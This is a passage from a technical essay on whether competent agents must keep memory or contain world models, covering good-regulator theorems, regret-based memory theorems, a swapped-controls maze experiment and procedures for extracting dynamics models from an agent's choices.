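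1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, which means that it maximises expected utility. (Theorems about low regret relax this condition.)
2. X arrives before Y, and the regulator has to keep any information it needs from X until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so M contains as little as the regulator can keep while still deciding optimally.
4. Y can present enough different decisions. If two values of X imply different posteriors, meaning different probabilities for W given X, there is at least one decision for which they also imply different best actions.

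To keep the proof simple, suppose there is always a single best action. Wentworth proves that M is then equivalent to the posterior, meaning that two values of X lead to the same memory state exactly when they imply the same posterior.

1. After data x, the expected utility of action a in decision y is Σ P(w | x) u(a, w, y), where the sum runs over the states w and u is the utility. The data affect this only through the posterior P(w | x). If x and x′ imply the same posterior, they therefore imply the same best action in every decision.
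2. If x and x′ imply different posteriors, then by condition 4 there is a decision in which their best actions differ. A regulator in the same memory state after both would act the same way in that decision, and so make a mistake after one of them. It therefore needs two memory states.
3. If x and x′ imply the same posterior, one memory state is enough for both, by step 1. Using two would store unnecessary information, which condition 3 rules out.

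M is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic for W.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two identical-looking urns. In one urn 75 per cent of the balls are red, in the other 25 per cent are, and the rest are white. An agent draws three balls from the chosen urn, putting each one back before drawing the next. Someone then offers it one of three bets on which urn it drew from. In the even bet, the agent has to name an urn, and wins 1 point if it is right or loses 1 if it is wrong. The other two are long bets, one on each urn, which win 1 point if the agent drew from that urn and lose 5 if it didn't. The agent can decline a long bet, and should do so unless the probability that it drew from that urn is above 5/6.

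There are eight possible sequences of red and white balls. Each red ball triples the odds that the urn is the mostly red one, and each white ball divides them by three, so the order doesn't matter. The eight sequences therefore lead to only four posteriors.

| Red balls | Sequences | Chance of mostly red urn | Even bet | Long bet on mostly red | Long bet on mostly white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
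| 3 | 1 | 96% | Mostly red | Accept | Decline |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | Mostly red | Decline | Decline |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | Mostly white | Decline | Decline |
| 0 | 1 | 4% | Mostly white | Decline | Accept |

No two rows have the same best action for all three bets, so the agent needs four memory states. They have an entropy of 1.99 bits, compared with 2.88 bits for the full sequence.

If the agent knows that it will only get even bets, condition 4 fails and two memory states (1 bit) are enough, one for "mostly red" and one for "mostly white". But if someone then offers it the long bet on the mostly red urn, it can't tell whether it drew two red balls or three. Accepting still gains 0.06 points per bet on average, but an agent that remembered the number of red balls would gain 0.34.

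This theorem assumes that the agent needs memory. If the agent could leave the three balls on the table until the bet arrived, it could look at them then and wouldn't need to store anything. The theorem shows what an agent has to remember when it can't look again.

It is less clear that M contains the posterior. A commenter on the post argues that only the whole regulator does. The agent with the urns could store the number of red balls. If the urns were 90 and 10 per cent red, it could store the same number, but two red balls would now imply a 90 per cent chance of the mostly red urn instead of 75, so the agent should accept a long bet that it would have declined before. The stored number is 2 in both cases, and the difference lies in how the agent uses it, which is part of its fixed structure. The running memory and the fixed structure amount to a state estimate only together.

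M can also be a fixed structure. In the comments on the post, a reader applies the theorem to training a neural network, with X as the training data, M as the network's weights and Y as a new input to classify. The weights summarise past data but stay the same while the network classifies new inputs, so a memoryless network could satisfy the theorem. Wentworth adds that applying it to any particular network would take some careful setup.

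### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. They consider agents and worlds that change in discrete steps without randomness. The observer decides which combinations of internal state and world state are acceptable. For a thermostat, these might be those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is a safe set, which is a set of acceptable combinations that the agent and world never leave once they are in it.

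The observer then ascribes to each internal state m a belief ψ(m), the set of world states that the agent supposedly considers possible. Virgo and colleagues call ψ a consistent belief map if these beliefs change as they would for a person who reasoned correctly. She would start with the world states in ψ(m), work out what each would become after her action, and rule out any that didn't fit her new observation. If the agent's next internal state is m′, then ψ(m′) must include every remaining world state. It can also include others, because the agent is allowed to forget.

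The observer can find a consistent belief map for any good regulator by letting ψ(m) contain every world state that appears with m in the safe set. If w is one of these states, the combination of m and w is in the safe set, so the next combination, m′ and w′, is too. Therefore w′ is in ψ(m′), as consistency requires. Because the safe set contains only acceptable combinations, the agent always "believes" that it is meeting its goal.

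Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when a thermostat's heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The sensor shows only whether the temperature is above 20.5 degrees, and the heater is on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. One safe set pairs "on" with 19 and 20 degrees, and "off" with 21 to 25 degrees. On this interpretation, the "on" state represents the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. If the next reading is still cold, the temperature must have risen from 19 to exactly 20. But the thermostat is in the same state as before, so its belief is still "19 or 20", whereas a thermostat with running memory could have recorded that the room is at 20.

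This thermostat is memoryless, but its beliefs still change as the room warms and cools. One of them is that the room is no colder than 19 degrees, which its current reading doesn't show. This belief follows from how the heater works and the assumption that the room started in the safe set, not from anything the thermostat has stored.

A doorstop is an even simpler good regulator. It has only one internal state, so the observer can ascribe only one belief to it, that the world is somewhere in the safe set. This belief never changes, however complicated the world around the doorstop and the model that the theorem ascribes to it may be. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast it with the model they would ascribe to a detective, who rules out suspects as she finds clues and questions witnesses. She needs running memory because her beliefs depend on evidence that is no longer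 in front of her.

Many systems fall in between, including Braitenberg's vehicles, which seem to do their tasks without any model. Virgo and colleagues think that a model is less trivial the more closely an agent and its world are intertwined, but they don't offer a way to measure this. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always start by building a model, since the model could be as trivial as the doorstop's.

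### Whether models belong to the system or the observer

Virgo and colleagues hold that an agent's model depends partly on the observer, who has to choose where the agent ends and the world begins, what the agent's goal is, and how it supposedly achieves that goal. The last choice includes picking a safe set. For the thermostat, a second observer could pick a smaller safe set that combines "on" only with 20 degrees and "off" only with 21. If the room starts at one of these temperatures, the heater alternates between on and off. This observer would describe the thermostat as always certain of the exact temperature, although the device itself has not changed.

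The system's behavior constrains these choices. For example, a consistent map can't assign the "on" state the belief that the room is at exactly 21 degrees. The room would warm to 22, the heater would go off, and two steps later the room would be at 20 degrees with the heater on again, contradicting the belief. So Virgo and colleagues say that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

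They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on treating things as if they had beliefs and goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a similar view, interpretationism, which holds that a system can have beliefs just by being suitably interpretable as having them. This seems to imply that even thermometers have beliefs. Dennett and others reply that an interpretation counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The doorstop clearly fails this test, because we can explain everything it does by saying that it is heavy and in the way. The detective passes, at least for ordinary observers. But someone who could follow every cell in her brain might be able to predict her actions without mentioning beliefs, so the result still seems to depend on who is explaining her behaviour.

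Ruffini's definition of a model depends less on interpretation. Ruffini treats the regulator and the world as computer programs, and says that the regulator contains a model if knowing its program makes the shortest description of the world's program shorter. Ruffini argues that the more a regulator simplifies the world's behavior, compared with the same world without the regulator, the more likely the two programs are to have something in common. The definition counts everything in the regulator's program, including its fixed structure, so a memoryless regulator can satisfy it. An observer still has to decide which of the world's outputs to measure.

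The navigator's logbook shows that the observer view is right about boundaries, but it doesn't follow that successful control requires a model in any further sense. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs they ascribe are the safe set "in disguise", so ascribing them adds nothing to the fact that the agent succeeds. The theorem therefore applies to every good regulator, but we can learn little from it about what is inside one.

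Other questions about models depend much less on interpretation. Once observers agree on a boundary and on how likely each state of the world is, they can calculate how much information an internal state adds to the present input, whatever they take the agent's goal to be. They can also intervene and see how long the effect lasts. Forcing the thermostat's heater on affects its internal state only until the next reading, but if someone moves the ship's position on the navigator's chart while she is in fog, she will keep steering for the wrong place until she sees the coast.

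## When does competence force an agent to remember?

A memoryless thermostat can satisfy most theorems about control. The classical results on POMDPs show that a belief state is enough for optimal action, but not that an agent needs one, even though the argument for memory looks more promising when agents face hidden state.

Kim reasons that an exact belief state would be enough for both prediction and control, and that a learned memory approximates it, and so concludes that memory is "a theoretical necessity, not merely an engineering convenience". But the sufficiency of belief states doesn't imply that memory is necessary. Memory may still be necessary in the problems Kim has in mind, where the current observation is not enough.

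Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of optimal action without a stored belief. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward's door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. The best plan is for the agent to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times behind one door than behind the other, and then open the other door. The agent can follow this plan by keeping a small count, without ever calculating a probability, although whoever worked out the plan needed to know that a lead of two makes the agent 97 per cent sure where the tiger is.

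The count is still a form of memory, and harder problems need more of it. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the agent needs a lead of five. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) add in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that an agent can compute a belief state only if it knows the dynamics perfectly. They survey agents that lack this knowledge and instead update some other internal state at each step and act on it.

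Hidden state sometimes makes no difference to what an agent should do. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that an agent loses nothing from uncertainty about the world if and only if one action is best in every state consistent with its history. For example, a navigator who doesn't know whether the harbour is ten or twelve miles ahead should hold her course either way.

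Proving that an agent needs memory therefore requires starting from its performance and showing that the agent would perform worse if it forgot something. Two papers from 2026 do this.

### Betting on what comes next

Nayebi reduces competence to a series of bets on tests. These tests are like those in predictive-state representations, but each specifies a set of possible results instead of a single sequence of observations. The agent bets on whether the result will fall in this set, which happens with probability p given the agent's history. It then carries out the test's actions and wins if it was right. The bet itself has no effect on the world.

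The best possible chance of winning is the larger of p and 1 − p. This equals 1/2 + m, where the margin m is the distance between p and 1/2. Regret is the fraction of this best chance that the agent misses. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, it wins with probability

(1 − w)(1/2 + m) + w(1/2 − m) = 1/2 + m − 2mw,

so its regret is 2mw ÷ (1/2 + m), or 4mw/(1 + 2m). This grows with the margin. If the margin is at least g, the regret is therefore at least cw, where

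c = 4g/(1 + 2g).

The constant c is close to 0 when the outcome is nearly a coin toss and close to 1 when the outcome is nearly certain. The memory theorem follows in four steps.

1. Take two histories, h and h′, that end with the same observation. Suppose that p is at least 1/2 + g after h and at most 1/2 − g after h′. The right bet is then yes after h and no after h′.
2. An agent that is in the same memory state after both bets yes with the same probability, q, after both. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after h and q after h′, which average 1/2 whatever q is.
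3. Its average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c/2.
4. Suppose an evaluator draws pairs of histories and tests at random, and cases like this make up a share s of the draws. Regret is never negative in the other cases, so the overall average is at least s × c/2.

The even process, in which 1s come only in runs of even length, is an example. Suppose an agent sees only the latest symbol, a 1, and has to bet on whether the next three symbols will be 100, 101 or 111. If the current run of 1s has odd length so far, one of these will come with probability 1. If it has even length so far, the probability is only 0.25, because 100 and 101 are impossible and 111 has probability 0.25. So g is 0.25 and c is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If such cases make up 30 per cent of the draws, the agent's regret is at least 0.3 × 0.67/2 = 0.1. An agent that always bets yes in these cases and makes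 no mistakes in the others has exactly this regret.

The theorem also works in reverse, so an agent with a regret of 0.02 can merge such histories in at most 6 per cent of the draws.

Wentworth's theorem assumed that the regulator decides optimally and that storing information is penalised. Nayebi's memory theorem needs neither assumption, since it starts from low average regret. It also rules out the ways that reactive robots and slime moulds do without internal memory. The agent can't move about to settle an ambiguity before it bets, because the test fixes its actions and the bet comes first. It can't rely on a visible mark it left in its surroundings either, because the two histories end with the same observation.

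The right answers to the tests have to vary. If the answer were almost always yes, an agent that always bet yes would have little regret and need no memory. Nayebi therefore assumes that the right answer is a confident yes on a fair share of the tests and a confident no on another fair share.

### What the bets reveal about predictions

An observer can learn little about the agent's predictions from even perfect bets of this kind, because each one shows only whether p is above or below 1/2. Nayebi proves this with a pair of simple worlds. In both, the agent starts in one of two hidden states that look the same. One state leads to an endless series of 0s and the other to an endless series of 1s. Suppose the probability of 0s is 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in the other. In both worlds, the best bet is yes if the test's set includes the series of 0s and no if it doesn't, so no number of even-odds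 bets can distinguish an agent that expects 0s with probability 0.6 from one that expects them with probability 0.9.

The solution is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, λ. The agent should choose the test if p is greater than λ. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that gives the 0s a probability of 0.6 will turn down six of them, and an agent that gives them 0.9 will turn down nine. The fraction of lotteries that the agent turns down is therefore an estimate of p. With K lotteries and an average regret of R, the average squared error of this estimate is at most

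2R + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, the estimate is off by at most 0.05. With a regret of 0.01, the typical error could be as large as 0.15.

Nayebi also shows that if the predictions change according to a linear rule, an observer can recover that rule from enough of these choices. The rule is a dynamics model, expressed in terms of what the agent will observe.

However, recovering a prediction doesn't show that the agent remembered anything. In the two worlds of 0s and 1s, the agent makes its choices at the start, when it has no past to draw on. If it acts as though the probability is 0.9, that figure must come from its fixed structure. The case for running memory depends on the theorem about merged histories.

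### When the agent doesn't know which rules apply

Nayebi extends that theorem to worlds with several regimes. If two regimes can look the same, and a confident bet that is right in one is wrong in the other, low regret forces the agent to keep track of which regime it is in. (Nayebi likens such lasting variables to emotions, but the proof requires only the tracking.)

Yamin and colleagues study a similar problem, in which the agent sees the complete present state but not the domain, meaning the set of dynamics that holds throughout the episode. Their separation theorem compares two domains, A and B, and assumes that for some goal there is a bottleneck, a state with two properties:

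- In each domain, every policy that is close enough to optimal is in this state at a certain time, no later than step T, with probability at least ρ. The time can differ between the domains.
- The good actions there in domain A are all different from the good actions in domain B. In each domain, every good action is better than every other action by at least Δ.

The agent chooses its actions using only its memory and the goal. The discount factor is γ. Suppose the agent's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most ε, for every goal and in every domain. If

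ε < ½ργᵀΔ,

then the agent's memory at the bottleneck must have different probabilities in the two domains. The proof has three steps.

1. If the agent takes a bad action at the bottleneck with probability b, this costs it at least Δb at that point, and at least ργᵀΔb counted from the start. The cost can't exceed ε, so b is at most ε/(ργᵀΔ), which is less than 1/2.
2. The agent therefore takes one of A's good actions with probability at least 1 − b in domain A. In domain B it does so with probability at most b, because there it has to take one of B's.
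3. Its action depends only on its memory and the goal. If its memory had the same probabilities in both domains, so would its actions, which contradicts step 2.

The closer the agent is to optimal, the more its memory must differ between the two domains. If ε is a tenth of ργᵀΔ and the domains are equally likely, someone reading the agent's memory at the bottleneck could correctly guess the domain at least 90 per cent of the time.

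An agent could satisfy this theorem by storing one bit that stands for "A" or "B", without any record of how the two differ. The decoder theorem is about when memory reveals the dynamics themselves, and it needs stronger assumptions. Yamin and colleagues add a set of probe goals, whose values depend only on what happens at the next step. They then assume that the agent's memory is enough to estimate the value of every action for every probe, in every domain and after every possible history, with an error of at most e. If two histories lead to the same memory state, these estimates are the same for both, so the true values can differ by at most 2e. The dynamics must therefore be nearly the same after both histories, as far as the probes can measure. A decoder can then assign to each memory state the dynamics that hold after any one of the histories leading to it. (If the probes only approximate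 the features of interest, the error is larger.)

The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumption, because a memory that can estimate the value of every one-step probe already predicts the next step. Being good at ordinary goals doesn't guarantee that an agent has such a memory. The theorem also doesn't require the memory to contain the details of the dynamics, since the decoder can supply them once the memory shows which domain applies.

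### A maze with swapped controls

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small maze, where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other going down. The agent starts three moves from the fork, and each arm is three moves long. In the normal domain the "up" and "down" keys work as labelled, and in the swapped domain they are reversed. The agent knows its position and which end it has to reach, but not which domain it is in. It earns 1 point for reaching the right end, earns nothing for reaching the wrong one or running out of time after 50 moves, and loses 0.01 points for each move.

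The researchers compared six kinds of agent, each trained eight times from different random starting points for 5,000 episodes. All of them learned to estimate the value of each action, and in testing they always took the action with the highest estimate. One was memoryless. Another had a window of its last three observations and the two actions between them. Two had recurrent networks, one of which also received the agent's previous action as an input. The last two, one memoryless and one recurrent, were told the domain.

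After training, Yamin and colleagues ran each agent for 800 episodes and recorded its internal state whenever it was at the fork. They fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess the domain from this state. They also trained a small network, the decoder, to predict the agent's next square from its internal state and its action. For comparison, they calculated the error rate of always guessing the most common next square.

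| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, later visits | Decoder error at the fork | Error without the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Three-step window | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, with own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Memoryless, told the domain | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

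On an agent's first visit to the fork, the probe was right 48 per cent of the time for all four agents that didn't know the domain, which is no better than chance. On later visits it was almost always right for the agents with memory, but it stayed at chance for the memoryless one.

The recurrent agent that was told the domain did no better than the one that had to infer it from its own moves, so the recurrent agents' failures probably come from difficulties in training rather than a lack of information.

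The decoder errors are harder to interpret because they combine first and later visits. An agent that always presses the same key when it first reaches the fork, and comes back if that was wrong, leaves the fork three times over two episodes, one in each domain. No decoder can predict where the key will lead on the two first visits, so it will be wrong about one of them. Its error is therefore at least one in three, the same as the three-step window's. The recurrent agents' lower errors may only mean that they returned to the fork more often.

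### Why the memoryless agent did worse than guessing

A memoryless agent that always presses "up" at the fork and keeps going reaches the right end half the time, but the trained memoryless agents had a success rate of only 0.19. An agent that always makes the same choice at the fork can succeed in at most one of the two domains for each goal, so eight training runs with two goals allow at most 16 successes. The success rates imply that the agents achieved six. In the other ten cases, they often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out.

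Yamin and colleagues explain that the same view at the fork called for opposite actions in different episodes, so the agent's estimates never settled. This is plausible, because Singh and colleagues had conjectured in 1994 that this way of learning, called Q-learning, generally fails to find the best memoryless policy that doesn't use chance, and *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that it often performs poorly when the world is only partly visible. Yamin and colleagues also write that their theorem predicts the result, but the theorem shows only that a memoryless agent can't be near-optimal in both domains. Such an agent could still score 0.50 by always pressing "up". The drop from 0.50 to 0.19 reflects how the agent learned, so the score of 0.19 makes having no memory look more harmful than it is.

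A memoryless agent can achieve more than 0.50 by sometimes acting at random, so the maximum that the paper claims holds only for agents that never do. For example, suppose the agent's goal is the upper end. At the fork and in the upper arm, it tosses a coin to choose between the two keys. In the lower arm, it always presses "up".

In the normal domain, pressing "up" in the lower arm always brings the agent back to the fork, so it can't reach the wrong end. It reaches the right one within the time limit about 97 per cent of the time. In the swapped domain, a single step into the lower arm leads to the wrong end. The agent has an even chance of stepping into the upper arm instead, and from there a one in three chance of reaching the end before it is back at the fork. Its chance of success, x, therefore satisfies

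x = ½(⅓ + ⅔x),

which gives x = 1/4. Averaged over the two domains, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. An agent with memory can do much better, because after one press it knows which key to use, and a wrong turn costs it only two moves.

### The first visit to the fork

On the first visit, no agent can have any information about the domain in its memory, because its history in the corridor is the same in both domains. But by the separation theorem, any agent close enough to optimal must have different memories in the two domains at the bottleneck, so no agent in this maze is close enough to optimal.

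With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that knows the domain reaches the right end in six moves, for a return of 0.892. An agent that first presses the wrong key needs eight moves and gets 0.855, which is 0.038 less. An agent that doesn't know the domain presses "up" with the same probability in both domains, so its chances of being wrong in each add up to 1. It does best in its worse domain by pressing "up" half the time, which lowers its expected return by 0.019 in both.

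The agent's shortfall would have to be less than ½ργᵀΔ to meet the theorem's condition. ρ is at most 1, and γᵀ is at most 0.97 because the fork is three moves from the start. The gap Δ is at most 0.0195, because an agent that stands still at the fork for one step loses only that much. The shortfall would therefore have to be below 0.0095, half of what any agent can achieve.

Meng and colleagues give a general formula for losses like this. If two hidden states have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and an agent that fails to take the best action loses at least Δ₁ in the first and Δ₂ in the second, then an agent that can't tell the states apart loses on average at least the smaller of p₁Δ₁ and p₂Δ₂. At the fork, an agent loses 0.039 by pressing the wrong key, and each domain has probability one half, so the formula also gives about 0.019 for a choice between the two keys.

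The theorem doesn't apply to later visits either. It covers only visits that every near-optimal policy makes, and an agent that knew the domain would never come back to the fork. The decoder theorem also fails on the first visit, because an agent with the same history in both domains can't estimate the value of a probe whose answer differs between them. The maze therefore illustrates the idea behind the two theorems but doesn't test them. Adding a lamp beside the corridor, lit only in the swapped domain and out of sight from the fork, would fix the problem for the separation theorem. An agent could then be optimal in both domains, but only by remembering whether the lamp was lit.

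The difficulty comes from the standard of comparison. Yamin and colleagues compare an agent with the best policy for its domain, which is in effect chosen with the domain already known. Nayebi compares it with the best bet it could make from its history, so the agent incurs no regret for what it could not have known. Nayebi's theorem can therefore cover later visits to the fork. By then the agent has seen what one key does, and a bet that "up" will take it up is certain to win in one domain and lose in the other. A memoryless agent bets the same way in both, so its average regret is one half.

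### Only what the tasks test

Under both results, an agent must remember a distinction only if its tasks depend on it. Nayebi calls necessity "task-relative" and notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test. For example, an agent that only guesses the next symbol of the even process can ignore whether the run of 1s is odd or even, but remembering it helps with the bet on the next three symbols.

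Yamin and colleagues build this limit into their definitions. They treat two domains as equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both for every goal, however different their dynamics. Even when two domains are not equivalent, an agent need not separate them in memory if some action is good enough in both. If every goal in the maze were a square in the corridor, an agent could be optimal without learning what the vertical keys do.

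What an agent must know also depends on how its goals are defined. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an optimal agent must know the dynamics of a world it can't fully see, but the goals in that proof refer to the world's true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may need to know much less. For example, with such goals, an agent that always gets the same observation can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

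An agent that performs well must remember a certain minimum, but it may remember more than its tasks require. Nayebi proves that two agents' memory states match one to one if their regret on the same tasks approaches zero and neither keeps distinctions the tasks don't require.

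## Can a system that keeps no record of its past still contain a model of the world?

An agent may need memory when its present input doesn't determine something relevant, such as where it is or which rules apply. It has no such need if it can see the complete state of a world whose rules never change. Richens and colleagues prove that even in such a world, an agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a model of the world's dynamics. They recover the model from choices the agent makes before it has any history. The model must therefore be in the agent's fixed structure, which makes this result the most serious objection to the claim that a memoryless system has no model of the world.

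### What the agent has to be good at

The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. The simplest goals are to do something now, to reach a state at the next step or to reach it eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer.

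For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent reaches a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 40 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or whether it plans.

### Reading a probability from first choices

Suppose a robot stands at a stiff door and has two actions, pushing and sounding its horn. A push opens the door with probability 0.7, and the door always swings shut one step later. An observer who doesn't know the figure 0.7 gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

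- Push first. Then, in 100 further pushes at the shut door, open it at most k times.
- Sound the horn first. Then, in 100 further pushes at the shut door, open it more than k times.

The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so it should pick the more likely option. The observer raises k one step at a time and watches the first action.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
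|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 37% | 63% | Horn |
| 69 | 45% | 55% | Horn |
| 70 | 54% | 46% | Push |
| 71 | 62% | 38% | Push |

The best first action changes at 70, so the observer estimates the probability as 70/100, or 0.7. (The published procedure subtracts half a step, which gives 0.695.) Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete dynamics model.

If p is the true probability, p̂ the estimate and n the number of trials, Richens and colleagues prove that

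|p̂ − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p) ÷ (n(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent, with p = 0.7 and n = 100, the error is at most √(0.21/100), or about 0.046. Each trial uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one, so 100 trials require a goal of depth 201. If the agent were competent only up to depth 100, only 49 trials would fit and the bound would be about 0.065.

The agent can be much worse than optimal. If δ is 0.5, the bound for 100 trials is again about 0.065, and the actual error in this example is smaller. The robot can choose an alternative only if it is at least half as likely as the other. It therefore has to sound its horn up to k = 67 and push from k = 72, so the estimate must be between 0.68 and 0.72.

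Simpler goals also work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* uses goals with only two sequences to choose from, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. At this door, an optimal robot would try for three successes in a row (34 per cent) over one failure (30 per cent), but for one failure over four successes in a row (24 per cent). The first choice implies that p is at least 0.682, and the second that it is at most 0.725.

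### Immediate goals and imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next step. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If pushing and kicking were equally likely to open the door, the same choices would be optimal whether both worked every time or hardly ever. The agent's choices therefore can't be used to narrow down the probabilities.

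An experiment tested the extraction on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed some goals completely, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031, so the remaining error probably came from gaps in the agents' own knowledge.

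However, each of these agents had built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can find a model known to be there, but not that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

Two later papers make weaker assumptions about the agent. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) consider agents that are competent only with actions that reliably do what they are meant to do, as when a robot hand next to a block tries to pick it up. They prove that the agent's policy contains a partial model covering those actions. The agent is also allowed to fail badly on a few tasks. If its chance of success is within 0.1 of the best possible on all but 1 per cent of tasks of depth 100, the chance that an estimated probability is off by 0.085 or more is at most about 1 per cent. This bound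 assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which seems optimistic, since an agent that misjudges one door will probably fail every task involving that door.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a separate guarantee for each transition. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, which locates the probability more precisely. For the door, an optimal agent's choices give an estimate of 0.698, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.005. But their procedure needs the true probability as an input, to check the agent against it. An auditor can therefore use it to test an agent in a world they already understand, but not to discover the dynamics of an unfamiliar one.

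### Whether such an agent needs memory

The policies in the theorem may depend on the whole history, but Richens and colleagues point out that they can also ignore it. Richens and colleagues allow for history because an agent working through a sequence of sub-goals generally has to know how far it has got. Suppose the goal is to push the shut door and later sound the horn while the door is shut. A memoryless robot that never acts at random does the same thing whenever the door is shut, so it always fails this goal, which other robots can achieve with certainty. A robot of this kind therefore can't satisfy the theorem's assumption for all goals, even if the goals are limited to depth two.

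Lu and colleagues prove a related result for agents that ignore their history and never act at random. If such an agent is not optimal, it violates the regret bound for some deep enough goal. They present this as a limit on general agents, but it covers only agents of this kind.

The goals that the extraction uses are much less demanding. Once the robot has taken its first action, it just has to push whenever the door is shut. It doesn't need to count its pushes or its successes, because neither number affects what it should do next. It only has to remember that the first step is over. Otherwise, a robot that chose the horn would keep sounding it forever.

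A robot that acts partly at random doesn't need even that. Suppose that when "more than k" is more likely, it sounds the horn with probability 0.99 and pushes with probability 0.01 at every step. Its first action is right 99 per cent of the time, and it will eventually make its 100 pushes, although this takes about 10,000 steps. When "at most k" is more likely, it always pushes. This robot has no memory at all, and its chance of success is always at least 99 per cent of the best possible.

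Cifuentes proves that an observer can recover the dynamics from agents that act at random, provided that δ is less than 1/2. The condition is needed because a robot that tosses a fair coin at every step succeeds at half of these goals, whatever k is, without containing any information about the door. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't use chance. For an optimal agent, 100 trials and a probability of 0.7, the error is at most 0.069 instead of 0.046.

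The proof even covers a robot that can't see the door. Because these goals have no deadline, moving at random after the first action achieves them as well as any other method. The robot could achieve a goal without any sign that it had. It would have a dynamics model but no useful estimate of the door's present state. As before, this result depends on goals that refer to the door's true state rather than to what the robot observes. When a task depends on facts that the agent saw earlier and can't see now, Nayebi's memory theorem applies.

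The argument for memory fails if "model" means a dynamics model. The extraction uses only an agent's first choices, made before it has any history to draw on, and a memoryless agent can make those choices well. The argument still holds if "model" means an estimate of a changing state that the present input doesn't determine.

### Fixed structure as inherited memory

A defender of the argument can fall back on the reply that fixed structure is itself memory, because training or ancestry shaped it.

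In information theory, a system's structure carries information about its world only if we consider all the worlds it might have been made for. A single rover's design carries zero bits about a gravity that is already known. But if thermostats are set differently in Norway and Egypt, their settings do carry information about the country.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the policy of a memoryless agent reveals in this way, assuming that the agent sees the complete state and never acts at random. They begin with no knowledge of the dynamics, treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. They then ask how much an observer learns from being told which policy is optimal for a given reward. If there are N states and m actions, the answer is exactly

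N log₂ m bits.

An agent that can take any of m actions in each of N states has mᴺ possible policies. In almost every world, exactly one of them is optimal. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state turns a world where one policy is optimal into an equally likely world where another is, so each policy is optimal in the same share of worlds. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible worlds to 1/mᴺ of the original set.

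With two states, two actions and a reward for being in one of the states, the policy carries 2 bits of information about the dynamics. Before seeing the policy, the observer expects each action to lead to the rewarded state with probability 1/2. After seeing it, the observer expects a probability of 2/3 for the action the policy takes and 1/3 for the other. The policy carries far too little information to determine the dynamics. For 20 states and five actions, it carries about 46 bits, while the dynamics consist of 1,900 independent numbers. An agent with many goals can reveal more because it has a different policy for each goal.

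The result also holds for agents that look only one step ahead, if they might start in any state. This doesn't contradict the theorem about immediate goals, because seeing an optimal agent push makes it more likely that pushing works well but doesn't rule out any particular probability of success.

The same reasoning shows what is right about the reply. Let W be the world, D the data or ancestral experience that shaped the system, and F its fixed structure. If F depends only on D and on chance unrelated to W, then

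I(F; W) ≤ I(D; W),

for the same reason that a memoryless state can't carry more information than its input. On average, then, whatever fixed structure reveals about which world it was made for must have come through the process that formed it. Richens and colleagues write that a capable agent "must have learned" its model. Strictly, their proof doesn't show this, because it uses only the agent's competence and would apply equally to an agent that someone had put together by luck. But with 20 states and five actions, a policy picked at random has about a one in 95 trillion chance of being optimal for a given reward. Competence is therefore very good evidence of a relevant past.

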